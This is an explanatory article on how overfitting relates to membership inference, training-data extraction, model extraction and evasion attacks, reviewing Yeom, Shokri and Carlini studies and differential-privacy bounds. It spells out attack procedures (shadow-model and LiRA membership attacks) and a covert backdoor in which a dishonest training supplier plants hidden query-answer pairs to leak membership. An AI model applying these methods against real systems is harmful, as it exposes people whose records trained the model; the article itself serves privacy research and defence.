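# Poor generalisation and vulnerability to model extraction and evasion attacks

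## What do overfitting, model extraction and evasion mean, and why are they linked?

A machine learning model generalises when the rule it learned from its training examples also works on new ones. The best-known way for a model to fail at this is overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely, including their accidents and errors, that the model does much better on them than on new ones. Security researchers and regulators also worry that overfitting makes a model easier to attack. Usually they mean that the model leaks information about its training data, but the broadest version of the claim also covers two attacks with quite different aims: model extraction, in which an attacker copies someone else's model by querying it, and evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong.

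### Training error, test error and the gap

A loss function puts a number on how badly a prediction misses. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss: 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over the training examples is the training error, and its average over fresh examples from the same source is the test error. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, use the difference between the two to define overfitting:

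generalisation gap = expected loss on new data − expected loss on the training data

With the 0-1 loss, this gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The expectations are taken over all the training sets one could have drawn, so strictly speaking the gap is a property of a training method, not of a single trained model. In practice, people train once and calculate the gap for that model. A model overfits when the gap is large, but how large is a matter of judgement because the definition only requires the loss on new data to be "much greater".

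In an invented example, 1,000 training points are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The true label is "left" below 0.5 and "right" above it, but 10% of the training labels were flipped at random. Model A gives each input the label of the nearest training point, while Model B uses a single threshold at 0.5.

A scores 100% on the training data because each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so A returns its recorded label even if that label was flipped. Suppose the test labels carry the same 10% noise. A's answer then matches the test label when neither the neighbour's label nor the test label has flipped (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or when both have (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A therefore scores about 82% on the test data, 18 points below its training score. (A few inputs very close to 0.5 have their nearest neighbour on the other side, but they are too rare to matter.) B scores about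 90% on both sets, so it has almost no gap. No rule could beat 90% on new data, since no rule can predict which labels will be randomly flipped.

Only 8 of the 18 points are accuracy that A loses on new data compared with B, and the other 10 come from the training data, where A scores higher by reproducing noise.

Memorisation is a narrower idea than overfitting because it concerns single examples. A model has memorised an example if its output on that example depends on the example having been in the training set. One way to check is to delete the example, train again and see whether the answer changes. Deleting a correctly labelled point from A's training set leaves A's answer at that spot unchanged 90% of the time, because the next nearest point usually carries the same label. Deleting a flipped point changes the answer 90% of the time. Averaged over the whole training set, the chance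 of a change is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, which equals the gap. Yeom and colleagues cite a general result by Shalev-Shwartz and others that explains this match: the average gap and the average effect of swapping out one training example are equivalent.

But the gap is an average, so it can hide memorisation concentrated in a few records. In A, the flipped points are a tenth of the data but account for half of the memorisation. For a more extreme case, suppose a model has a million training records and gets 100 unusual ones right only because they were in the training set. The model has memorised all 100, but they add only 0.01 percentage points to the gap, which nobody would notice in a test report.

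Some authors use "memorisation" more loosely. In *Parameters or Privacy* (2022), a paper on models with far more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their data, it means reaching zero error on the training set. Such models can do that and still have a small error on test data, so memorisation in this looser sense can also occur without a large gap between training and test error.

### What "poor generalisation" can mean

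People use the phrase for at least three different conditions, and a statement that is true of one may well be false of another.

A large gap between training and test accuracy, as in Model A, is the condition closest to overfitting. Low test accuracy is a different problem, which can occur with or without a gap. For example, a model that answers "left" to everything scores about 50% in both training and testing, so it is useless but has no gap. It is also hard to see what anyone could learn from it about any particular training point, because its answer never varies.

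A model can also fail on data unlike its training data. For example, a hospital might train a model on its own patients and sell it to a clinic whose patients are much older. The generalisation gap doesn't measure this kind of failure, because Yeom and colleagues draw the training examples and the new examples from the same distribution. Suppose that in a new population the true label changes at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Model B is now wrong about the strip between 0.5 and 0.6, and its accuracy on noisy labels drops from 90% to 82%. Model A gets the same score on new examples from the original population. Someone who saw only these two scores might call both models poor generalisers, but only A has fitted the chance details of its training set.

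### Four attacks

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model and to relevant data. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has the whole model and can inspect its parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Some black-box services return only a label, while others also return a confidence score. *ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes between attackers who hold part of the training set, those who hold similar data from the same source, and those who hold no data.

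Nearest-neighbour models like A are a special case, as the ICO points out, because they store training data by design. Anyone who receives the model file has the data without an attack. Attacking A is therefore only useful to someone who doesn't have the file and has to query the model from outside.

In **membership inference**, the attacker has a particular example and wants to know whether it was in the training set of the model under attack, called the target model. The ICO gives the example of a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. An attacker who works out that someone's record was in the training data learns that this person visited one of the hospitals in the data, which may itself be sensitive.

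Yeom and colleagues define the attack as a game. A referee draws a training set, trains the model and tosses a coin to decide whether the attacker receives a random training example or a fresh example from the same distribution. The attacker then uses the model to guess which it is. The attacker's score, called the membership advantage, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An attacker who answers "member" for 70% of members and 40% of non-members has an advantage of 0.3, while random guessing gives 0. Because both kinds of example come from the same distribution, any advantage has to come from the model.

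In **training-data extraction**, the attacker tries to recover a training example they don't have, such as a sentence, a photograph or a patient's record. They may have black-box or white-box access to the model. The attack succeeds if the recovered item matches something in the training set, though how close the match has to be is open to argument. The ICO describes an attack on a face-recognition system in which researchers submitted many random images and used the returned names and confidence scores to reconstruct faces. The results were imperfect, but human reviewers matched them to the right people with 95% accuracy.

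Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) take a narrower view of what attacks of this type, called model inversion, can recover. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they say that model inversion produces images that resemble the training images but can't directly reconstruct the training data.

In **model extraction**, the attacker wants the model itself, or a working substitute, but can see only its answers to queries. An attacker with white-box access would already have the model. A common method is to send in many inputs, record the outputs and train a new model on the pairs. Liu and colleagues judge the copy by agreement, the share of test inputs on which it and the target give the same answer. Agreement rewards the copy for reproducing the target's mistakes, so a copy could be more accurate than the original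 and still score badly.

In an **evasion** attack, the attacker tries to get a wrong answer from a model in use. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines evasion in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) as a search for small changes to an input that produce a large change in the output. It compares the altered input, called an adversarial example, to an optical illusion. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system misread as speed-limit signs. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which change will do the most damage, while one with black-box access has to find it by trial or indirectly.

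Whether an evasion attack succeeds depends on how large a change the rules allow. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Evasion is therefore usually measured by the robust error, the share of inputs for which some allowed small change makes the model misclassify. An attacker who evades or copies a model need not care what was in its training set. This matters to the argument because overfitting is by definition a relation between a model and its training set.

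### Two attacks with one name

"Extraction" can mean taking the training data or taking the model. NIST's taxonomy lists "Model Extraction" under attacks on predictive systems and "Data Extraction" under attacks on generative ones, but classes both as privacy compromises. ENISA uses one category, "oracle" attacks, for all attacks that feed in crafted inputs and study the outputs, which includes both model extraction and membership inference.

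The name "information extraction" is no clearer. According to Cyber Daily, a security news site, *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023), a guide for developers from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), groups attacks under three headings: evasion, information extraction, and poisoning and backdoors.

Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. In their survey *Inference Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) complain of a "confusing naming system" in which model extraction is also called model inference, and model inversion has several meanings depending on the writer. As a result, a claim such as "overfitting makes extraction easier" may be well supported for extracting training data but unsupported for extracting models, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which one the writer meant.

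### The common claim

The ICO calls overfitting one possible cause of vulnerability to privacy attacks. It describes an overfitted model as one that is "almost remembering particular examples" instead of learning general patterns, and attributes this to too many features, too few training examples, or both. The ICO says that avoiding overfitting helps against privacy attacks and improves predictions on new cases, but that models that don't overfit can still be vulnerable.

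The advice has become a checklist item. One way for an organisation to meet expectations in the ICO's *Information security and integrity*, part of its audit toolkit, is to make sure its models are not open to privacy attacks through overfitting. The item omits the caveat. It also belongs to a control that groups "model inversion, membership inference or adversarial examples" together as privacy attacks, although adversarial examples are used for evasion. The ICO doesn't claim that less overfitting means less evasion, but an auditor working down the list could easily get that impression.

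Other official texts don't support the wide version. ENISA lists missing checks for abnormal inputs and a lack of training on adversarial examples among the weaknesses behind evasion. For oracle attacks, it lists poor access control and outputs that reveal too much about the model. It doesn't list overfitting for either. Vassilev and colleagues name memorisation, not overfitting, as a partial explanation for why training examples can be recovered from a model.

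The attacks are also linked in a way that doesn't depend on overfitting. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has recovered the model's parameters can launch stronger white-box attacks. Liu and colleagues make the same point about adversarial examples. Two attacks can therefore occur together because one enabled the other, without any shared cause in how the model generalises.

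The argument that overfitting matters is most convincing for membership inference. If a model behaves differently on its training examples than on other data, the difference is a clue to what was in the training set, and the generalisation gap measures the average size of that difference. The ICO explains that a model may be disproportionately confident about a person whose record was in its training data, and that an attacker can see this in the model's scores. Yeom and colleagues formalised the idea and showed that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference.

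The argument that overfitting makes evasion easier is plausible, but it relies more on intuition. An overfitted classifier bends its decision boundary, the line at which its answer switches, around individual training points, including mislabelled ones. More bends should leave more inputs close to the boundary, so that a smaller change to an input switches the answer. However, the generalisation gap compares two averages over ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker searches for the worst input in the neighbourhood, and the definition of the gap doesn't connect the two. The argument may also appeal partly because "poor generalisation" has looser meanings. An adversarial example is arguably an extreme case of data unlike the training data, and a model can fail on such data without any gap.

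It is hard to find even an intuitive explanation of how overfitting affects model extraction. Perhaps an overfitted model's answers carry more detail, which gives the attacker more information, but the copy then has more detail to reproduce. Liu and colleagues ran membership inference and model extraction attacks on the same image classifiers and found that the models most exposed to membership inference tended to be the least exposed to extraction. They attributed this to overfitting.

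## What did Yeom and colleagues show about overfitting and privacy leakage?

Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert a model's generalisation gap directly into an advantage in membership inference, so a model that overfits necessarily leaks something about which examples were in its training set. They also proved that leakage does not imply overfitting, by constructing models that leak almost everything about membership while generalising nearly as well as normal ones.

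### The rules of the game

In their membership game, the attacker knows the example, its label, the size of the training set and the distribution the data came from. The coin is fair, so an attacker who wins a share p of the rounds has an advantage of 2p − 1, which equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

The referee draws the fresh examples from the whole distribution, without removing those already in the training set, so that any advantage must come from the model. Occasionally a fresh example will also be in the training set, and the referee then marks the attacker wrong for saying "member". The highest possible advantage is therefore 1 − μ, where μ is the chance that a fresh draw repeats a training example. For detailed records such as medical histories, μ is normally tiny.

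### Turning the gap into an attack

Suppose that the loss on an example is never below 0 or above some constant B. The attacker queries the model, calculates its loss on the example, and says "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. On average, this gives:

true positive rate = 1 − (expected loss on the training data)/B

false positive rate = 1 − (expected loss on new data)/B

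Subtracting the second line from the first gives Theorem 2 of the paper:

membership advantage = generalisation gap/B

With the 0-1 loss, B is 1 and the attacker no longer needs randomness. The attacker says "member" when the model gets the example right and "non-member" otherwise. Against Model A, the nearest-neighbour classifier from the earlier example, the attacker says "member" for all the training examples and 82% of the new ones, so the advantage is 1.00 − 0.82 = 0.18 and the attacker wins 59% of the rounds. Against Model B, which scores 90% on both training and new data, the attacker has no advantage.

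The attacker learns more from a wrong answer than from a right one. Model A never gets a training example wrong, so a wrong answer proves that the example wasn't in the training set. A right answer is only weak evidence that it was, because about 55% of the examples that the attacker calls members are members (1.00 out of 1.82).

Theorem 2 gives the score of one crude attacker, so a large generalisation gap guarantees some leakage. A cleverer attacker may do much better against the same model, so the model may still be unsafe when the gap is small.

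The gap is also an average, and the risk to individual records can vary a lot around it. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) examines this variation for linear regression with normally distributed data. To a first approximation, the expected gap for a single record depends on the combination of how far its label lies from the true trend and its leverage, which is how strongly its position lets it pull the fitted line towards itself. A patient with an unusual combination of features and an unusual outcome is therefore more exposed than the average suggests.

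### When errors follow a bell curve

A regression model predicts a number, such as a drug dose, and its squared error has no upper limit, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. For this case, Yeom and colleagues assume that the model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ_S on the training data and a larger standard deviation σ_D on new data. Small errors then point towards membership and large ones away from it. The attacker finds the size of error that is equally likely in both cases and says "member" for anything smaller. With r = σ_D/σ_S, Theorem 3 gives the advantage as

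erf(r × √(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1)))

where erf(x/√2) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls within x standard deviations of its mean.

If the errors on new data are spread twice as widely as those on the training data (r = 2), the cut-off is about 1.36 times σ_S. About 83% of members have errors below it, compared with about 50% of non-members, so the advantage is about 0.32. The advantage is 0 when the two spreads are equal and approaches 1 as r grows.

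Developers often publish only one error figure, so the attacker may not know σ_D. The attacker can instead put the cut-off at σ_S. For r = 2, this lowers the advantage only slightly, to about 0.30. But with this cut-off the advantage can never exceed 0.68, however badly the model overfits, because only 68% of the training errors fall within one standard deviation.

Yeom and colleagues tried both versions on decision trees and on ridge regression, a type of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They used gene-expression data from rat eyes, the records of 4,819 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, and film ratings from 2,416 Netflix users. For each setting, they trained on a random 75% of the data, ran the attack, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

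When the attacker knew both spreads, the results agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only σ_S, the attack did much better than the formula predicted, and sometimes better than the attack that used both. This was because far more training errors were close to zero than in a normal distribution, so a lower cut-off often worked better. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version of the paper, gives the spreads for two heavily overfitted models. For a decision tree, the spread was 0.39 on the training data and 0.95 in cross-validation, which estimates the error on new data. For a ridge model, the spreads were 0.28 and 0.89.

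### One query against dozens of models

The best-known membership attack at the time was far more elaborate. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had the attacker train "shadow models", which imitate the target model but have training sets that the attacker knows. The attack goes as follows:

1. Collect or generate data similar to the target's training data, and train a number of shadow models on it, if possible with the same software or cloud service as the target.
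2. Query each shadow model with its own training examples and with examples it has never seen, labelling the outputs "in" and "out".
3. Train a classifier on these labelled outputs to tell "in" from "out", with a separate classifier for each category that the target can predict.
4. Query the target with the example in question and run the classifier on the answer.

The attacker doesn't always need real data for the first step. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model that Google's prediction service had trained on shopping records, using artificial records they generated by changing features at random and keeping the changes that made the model more confident. Each record took 156 queries on average. Compared with using real data, precision (the share of examples flagged as members that really were members) fell only from 0.935 to 0.896, but recall (the share of members that the attack found)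 fell from 0.99 to 0.53. Precision was below 0.1 for a few categories with very few training examples, where the method struggled to generate realistic records.

Yeom and colleagues' attack needs only one query. It compares the model's loss on the example with its average training loss, which developers often publish. The targets were convolutional neural networks, the usual type for images at the time. The table below gives the precision of the two attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. Half the test examples were members, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5. Yeom and colleagues reported recall above 0.99 for both attacks.

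| Data | One query (Yeom and colleagues) | Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 |

If we treat recall as 1, the one-query precisions correspond to advantages of about 0.02, 0.56 and 0.86. The simple attack achieved most of what the shadow-model attack did with a tiny fraction of the work, which suggests that much of the signal the shadow models pick up is just the lower loss on training examples.

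The comparison is a bit rough, though. Shokri and colleagues attacked their own networks on the two CIFAR sets, but their MNIST target was a model trained by Google's service, whose design they couldn't see. The original paper also overstates how many shadow models the rival attack needs, putting the number in the "hundreds". Shokri and colleagues used 100 for each CIFAR set and 50 for MNIST, and the journal version changes the word to "dozens". On CIFAR-100, the difference between 0.874 and 0.99 is large for anyone who needs to be sure about a particular person, because about one in eight of the simple attacker's claims that someone was in the training data is false, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the rival attack.

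### How closely leakage follows the gap

Shokri and colleagues had already noticed that leakage rises with overfitting, "but only for models of the same type". They trained models on the same shopping records, sorted into 100 categories, using Google's service and two configurations of Amazon's. Of the two Amazon models, the one with the larger gap between training and test accuracy (0.50 compared with 0.47) leaked more, with a median attack precision of 0.84 compared with 0.74. The Google model had a gap of only 0.34 but leaked the most, with a median attack precision of 0.94.

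Among models from the same service, a larger gap didn't always mean a more precise attack either. Two Google models, one for location records and the other for shopping records in 50 categories, had gaps of 0.33 and 0.31, but the attack's precision was 0.68 on the first and 0.86 on the second. Shokri and colleagues put such differences down to the structure of the model, the number of categories and the variety of the training data.

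None of this contradicts Theorem 2, which only fixes the advantage of an attacker who uses the loss in one particular way. Another of their tests shows how much other information can add. On the shopping data, the attack had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00 when the network returned its full list of probabilities. When the network returned only a label, precision fell to 0.60 and recall was 0.99. The label-only figures imply that the attack flagged about 66% of non-members. An attacker who says "member" whenever the label is right would also flag 66% of them, because that was the network's test accuracy. So with labels alone, the elaborate attack seems to have done about as well as the simple one.

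On hospital records, the label-only attack wrongly flagged about 46% of non-members as members, somewhat fewer than the network's 55% accuracy on new records would suggest. Shokri and colleagues point out that a network can make different mistakes on members and non-members, and that an attacker can use this too.

They also changed the amount of overfitting directly, by penalising large parameters during training. On the shopping data, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy from 0.66 to 0.72 and lowered the attack's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.77. A penalty ten times larger lowered the attack's accuracy to 0.53, close to guessing, but test accuracy fell to 0.63. Because the data and the basic network stayed the same, this is better evidence that overfitting causes leakage than a correlation between different models. Still, the penalty may change more than the gap between training and test accuracy.

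Newer work finds a similar pattern. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), the accuracy of most attack methods rises as the gap between training and test accuracy grows. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) also finds a clear upward trend, but success rates differ by up to a factor of ten between models with the same accuracy gap. At a given gap, models with higher test accuracy tended to be easier to attack. The gap is therefore a reasonable way to predict which of two otherwise similar models leaks more, but it predicts the amount of leakage poorly.

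### Leaking without overfitting

A program that publishes its training set alongside its predictions would be enough to show that privacy can leak without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues admit that this example is unconvincing, because the leak would be obvious and the program might not be much use as a model. Theorem 4 deals with a subtler case, in which the supplier of the training software is secretly working with the attacker.

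The two share some secret keys. Each key defines two scrambling functions, F and G, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. F turns an input into a different, meaningless input, and G turns the original input into an arbitrary label. The software trains a model in the normal way, then modifies it so that, for every training input x, it returns G(x) when queried with F(x). The model answers all other queries normally.

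To find out whether x was in the training set, the attacker calculates F(x) for each key, sends it to the model and checks whether the answers match G(x) every time. Members always pass. A non-member passes only by luck, and with ten possible labels and three keys the chance is about one in a thousand. In general, the advantage is

1 − μ − 2^(−mk)

where k is the number of keys, m is the number of bits needed to write down a label, and μ is again the chance that a fresh example repeats a training example. An ordinary user will almost never hit one of the secret inputs by accident, so the gap barely changes. The proof does make some assumptions, mainly that the loss has an upper limit, that the original training method doesn't overfit, and that an input fully determines its label.

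A model with a hard-coded list of exceptions would look suspicious on inspection, so Yeom and colleagues also tried a version that hides the leak in the parameters of an ordinary neural network. The software adds the scrambled inputs and labels to the training data and trains the network as usual. With three keys, the network has to learn three meaningless examples for every real one.

Only larger networks could do this. Above a certain size, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reached 0.98 on CIFAR-100. The subverted networks were less accurate than normal ones by only 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. The attack worked about equally well on the larger MNIST networks, which had a gap below 0.02, and the larger CIFAR-100 networks, which had a gap of at least 0.8.

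These networks have memorised thousands of random labels, which could be called overfitting. But the generalisation gap barely reflects this, because it compares ordinary training examples with ordinary new ones, and the networks behave almost normally on both. An auditor who checked only the gap on the MNIST network would see nothing wrong.

A more serious limitation is that the result depends on a dishonest supplier. It proves that a small gap can't rule out leakage, and the risk is real for anyone who trains on private data with closed-source software or someone else's cloud service. But it doesn't show how often honest training produces a model that leaks without overfitting. Measuring that requires experiments on honestly trained models. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) is one of several later works to find vulnerable training examples in models that don't overfit.

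### Guessing a missing attribute

Yeom and colleagues also studied attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants to fill in the rest. For example, the attacker may know a patient's age, weight and warfarin dose and want to find out which version of a gene the patient has. The attacker runs the model with each version and chooses the one whose predicted dose best matches the known dose, allowing for how common each version is.

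The attacker's score is their accuracy on people in the training set minus their accuracy on people in general. It depends on overfitting and also on the influence of the attribute, meaning how much the model's output changes when the attribute changes. Suppose that the attribute has two equally likely values, that switching between them moves the prediction by τ, and that the errors follow the same bell curves as before. Theorem 5 gives the advantage as

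½ × (erf(τ / (2√2 σ_S)) − erf(τ / (2√2 σ_D)))

When σ_S = 1 and σ_D = 2, the advantage is 0 at τ = 0, because the model's answers contain no information about the attribute. The advantage peaks at about 0.16 when τ is about 2.7. By τ = 10 it has fallen below 0.01, because the attacker guesses correctly for practically all members and for over 99% of everyone else.

An attacker who knows everybody's genes can therefore have an advantage near zero. Yeom and colleagues defined advantage this way to separate what a model reveals about its training set from what it has learned about the population. In the journal version, they explain that advantage measures the risk a patient takes by joining a medical study. The researcher's decision to release the model creates a different risk, which reducing overfitting may not reduce.

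On the warfarin data, the attack on two genes worked better the more the model overfitted, though its advantage stayed below that of membership inference. On the Netflix data, no attack could effectively work out whether a user had watched a particular film.

### A limit on every attacker

Since a small gap doesn't guarantee privacy, a developer who wants a guarantee has to limit something else. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible results,

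Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A δ above zero allows a small probability that this guarantee fails.

Their method for neural networks, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of repeatedly adjusting the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. Each step works like this:

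1. Pick a random group of training examples and calculate the gradient for each one separately, which shows how that example would change the parameters.
2. Clip every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C down to length C, so that no example can pull harder than that.
3. Add the gradients together, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the group size.
4. Adjust the parameters using the noisy average, and add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

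Every training step adds to the privacy loss, and a crude way of adding up these losses overestimates the total. In one example with 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues' accounting method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best previous method gives 9.34 for the same training run.

A limit on the influence of one record is also a limit on membership inference. Take δ = 0 and treat the attacker's guess as part of the result. The attacker can then be at most e^ε times as likely to say "member" about an example that was in the training set as about one that wasn't. So the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, and subtracting one from the other gives Theorem 1 of Yeom and colleagues:

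membership advantage ≤ e^ε − 1

The bound holds for every attacker, including one who can inspect the model's parameters. But Yeom and colleagues note in the journal version that it is only informative if ε is below ln 2 (about 0.69), since advantage can't exceed 1. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) adds that the bound doesn't apply when δ is above 0, as is usual in deep learning.

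Later work has tightened it. *That which we call private* (2019) gives 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε). According to *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022), a further improvement brought this down to (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ = 0, the three bounds compare as follows:

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε) | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.63 | 0.46 |
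| 10 | no limit | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The tightest of these bounds comes from *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020), which also points out a weakness in the game. The referee draws every example independently, but real training records may be related. If all the patients in a training set come from one hospital, for instance, the attacker may recognise the hospital instead of the patient, and the bounds in the table don't cover that case.

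A published ε is also easy to misread because papers define a one-record difference between datasets differently. Abadi and colleagues add or remove a record, whereas Yeom and colleagues swap one record for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so an ε under the first definition can correspond to as much as 2ε under the second.

By Theorem 2, the gap divided by B is the advantage of one particular attacker. Differential privacy limits the advantage of all attackers, so it must also limit the gap. With the 0-1 loss, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the average gap can't be more than about 5 percentage points. Strong privacy therefore rules out heavy overfitting, but by Theorem 4 a model can avoid overfitting and still not be private.

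*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that DP-SGD often reduces performance significantly and is very sensitive to settings such as the clipping limit and the amount of noise. A model trained this way may have a small gap between its accuracy on training and unseen data, but low accuracy on both.

### Where the proofs stop

Yeom and colleagues proved nothing about model extraction or evasion, and their argument doesn't apply to either. Theorem 2 can link the attacker's score to the generalisation gap because both are differences between members and non-members of the training set. Model extraction is scored by the copy's agreement with the original on test inputs, and evasion by the mistakes it causes. Neither score compares members with non-members, so the gap doesn't determine either one. The journal version discusses evasion only because Yeom and colleagues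 found that training a model to resist it can make membership inference easier.

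## Can a model that generalises well still leak its training data?

Yes, an attacker can sometimes tell with high confidence that a particular record was in the training set, even when an honestly trained model's accuracy on new data is within about one percentage point of its training accuracy. Some language models also reproduce long passages of their training text.

### How an average hides the exposed records

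Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 10,000 patient records and the model memorises 100 of them completely. It classifies each of those 100 correctly only because that record was in the training set, but it would classify any of the other 9,900 correctly even if that record had been left out. If 1% of new patients are unusual in the same way as the memorised ones, the model will misclassify them. It therefore scores 100% on the training data and 99% on new data, a gap most developers would be very happy with.

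Two attackers can have the same membership advantage of 0.01 but differ in how often their claims are correct. The first says "member" whenever the model gets a record right, which gives a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 99%. The second says "member" only if the record is one of the unusual kind and the model gets it right, which gives a true positive rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 0%. If half the records they test are members, about half of the first attacker's claims are false, while the second attacker is never wrong. The second attacker identifies all 100 memorised patients with certainty but learns nothing about the other 9,900.

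The catch is that the second attacker has to know how the model would have treated a record if it hadn't trained on it.

### Testing each example against itself

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built an attack around this comparison. They first tested how well the one-query attack of Yeom and colleagues identifies members, using an image classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 92% test accuracy and an 8-point generalisation gap. Overall, the attack was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it should most reliably identify as members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it should most reliably identify as non-members, it was right every time.

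Low loss on a picture is weak evidence that the model trained on it, because many pictures are easy. A clear photograph of a horse will have a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should fix a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and count how many training-set members an attack finds at that rate. Overall accuracy treats a missed member and a false claim of membership as equally bad, which they rarely are for an attacker. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest also has the same overall accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody.

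Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, works like this:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the example and half don't.
2. Query each shadow model for its confidence p in the example's correct label, and convert p to log(p/(1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
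3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the example, and another to the scores of the models that didn't.
4. Query the target model and convert its confidence in the same way.
5. Divide the probability density of the target's score under the first distribution by its density under the second. Say "member" if the ratio is above a threshold, which sets the false positive rate.

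This design follows the Neyman-Pearson lemma. At any given false positive rate, no test finds more true positives than one that puts a threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Applying the lemma exactly would require the likelihood of the whole trained model, which nobody can calculate, so LiRA uses the likelihood of a single score instead.

Two photographs with invented scores show why the ratio helps. An ordinary one scores 6.2 on average if the model trained on it and 6.0 if it didn't. An odd one averages 4 if the model trained on it and −2 if it didn't. All the standard deviations are 1. If the target model's score on the ordinary photograph is 6.2, the ratio is about 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way. If its score on the odd one is 3.5, the ratio is more than three million. An attacker who looked only at the loss would pick the ordinary photograph as more likely to be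 in the training data, because the model is more confident about it.

The table compares LiRA, using 256 shadow models, with the two older attacks from the previous section. The first two columns of figures give the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, members found | CIFAR-10, overall accuracy | CIFAR-100, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
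| One query (Yeom and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

LiRA's overall accuracy is only slightly higher than that of the other attacks. It finds more members mostly because it compares each example's score with other scores for that same example. When Carlini and colleagues gave the one-query attack the converted scores and several queries, but kept a single threshold for all examples, it still found only 0.1% of the members on CIFAR-10.

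Even a false positive rate of 0.1% may be too high in practice. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of a million are in a training set, and an attacker tests everyone. If the attack performed as LiRA did on CIFAR-10, it would correctly flag 84 members but also about 1,000 other people. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, where LiRA found 2.2% of members, it would flag 22 members and about 10 others, so about two-thirds of the people flagged would be members.

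Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation, but the attacker doesn't need any of the target's data. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models were trained on separate pictures, but less well when those pictures came from a different source. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models that weren't trained on the example, and checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models.

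### Similar gaps, very different leakage

Carlini and colleagues used this stronger attack to revisit overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of various designs and sizes and plotted the share of members found against the gap between training and test accuracy. Models with larger gaps tended to leak more, but some models with identical gaps differed in vulnerability by a factor of 100, and more accurate models were generally easier to attack.

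All three image models scored 100% on their training data, but their test accuracy was 90% on CIFAR-10, 65% on ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection) and 60% on CIFAR-100. LiRA's average success rose with the gap between training and test accuracy. At low false positive rates, however, the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack than the ImageNet model, even though its gap was less than a third as large.

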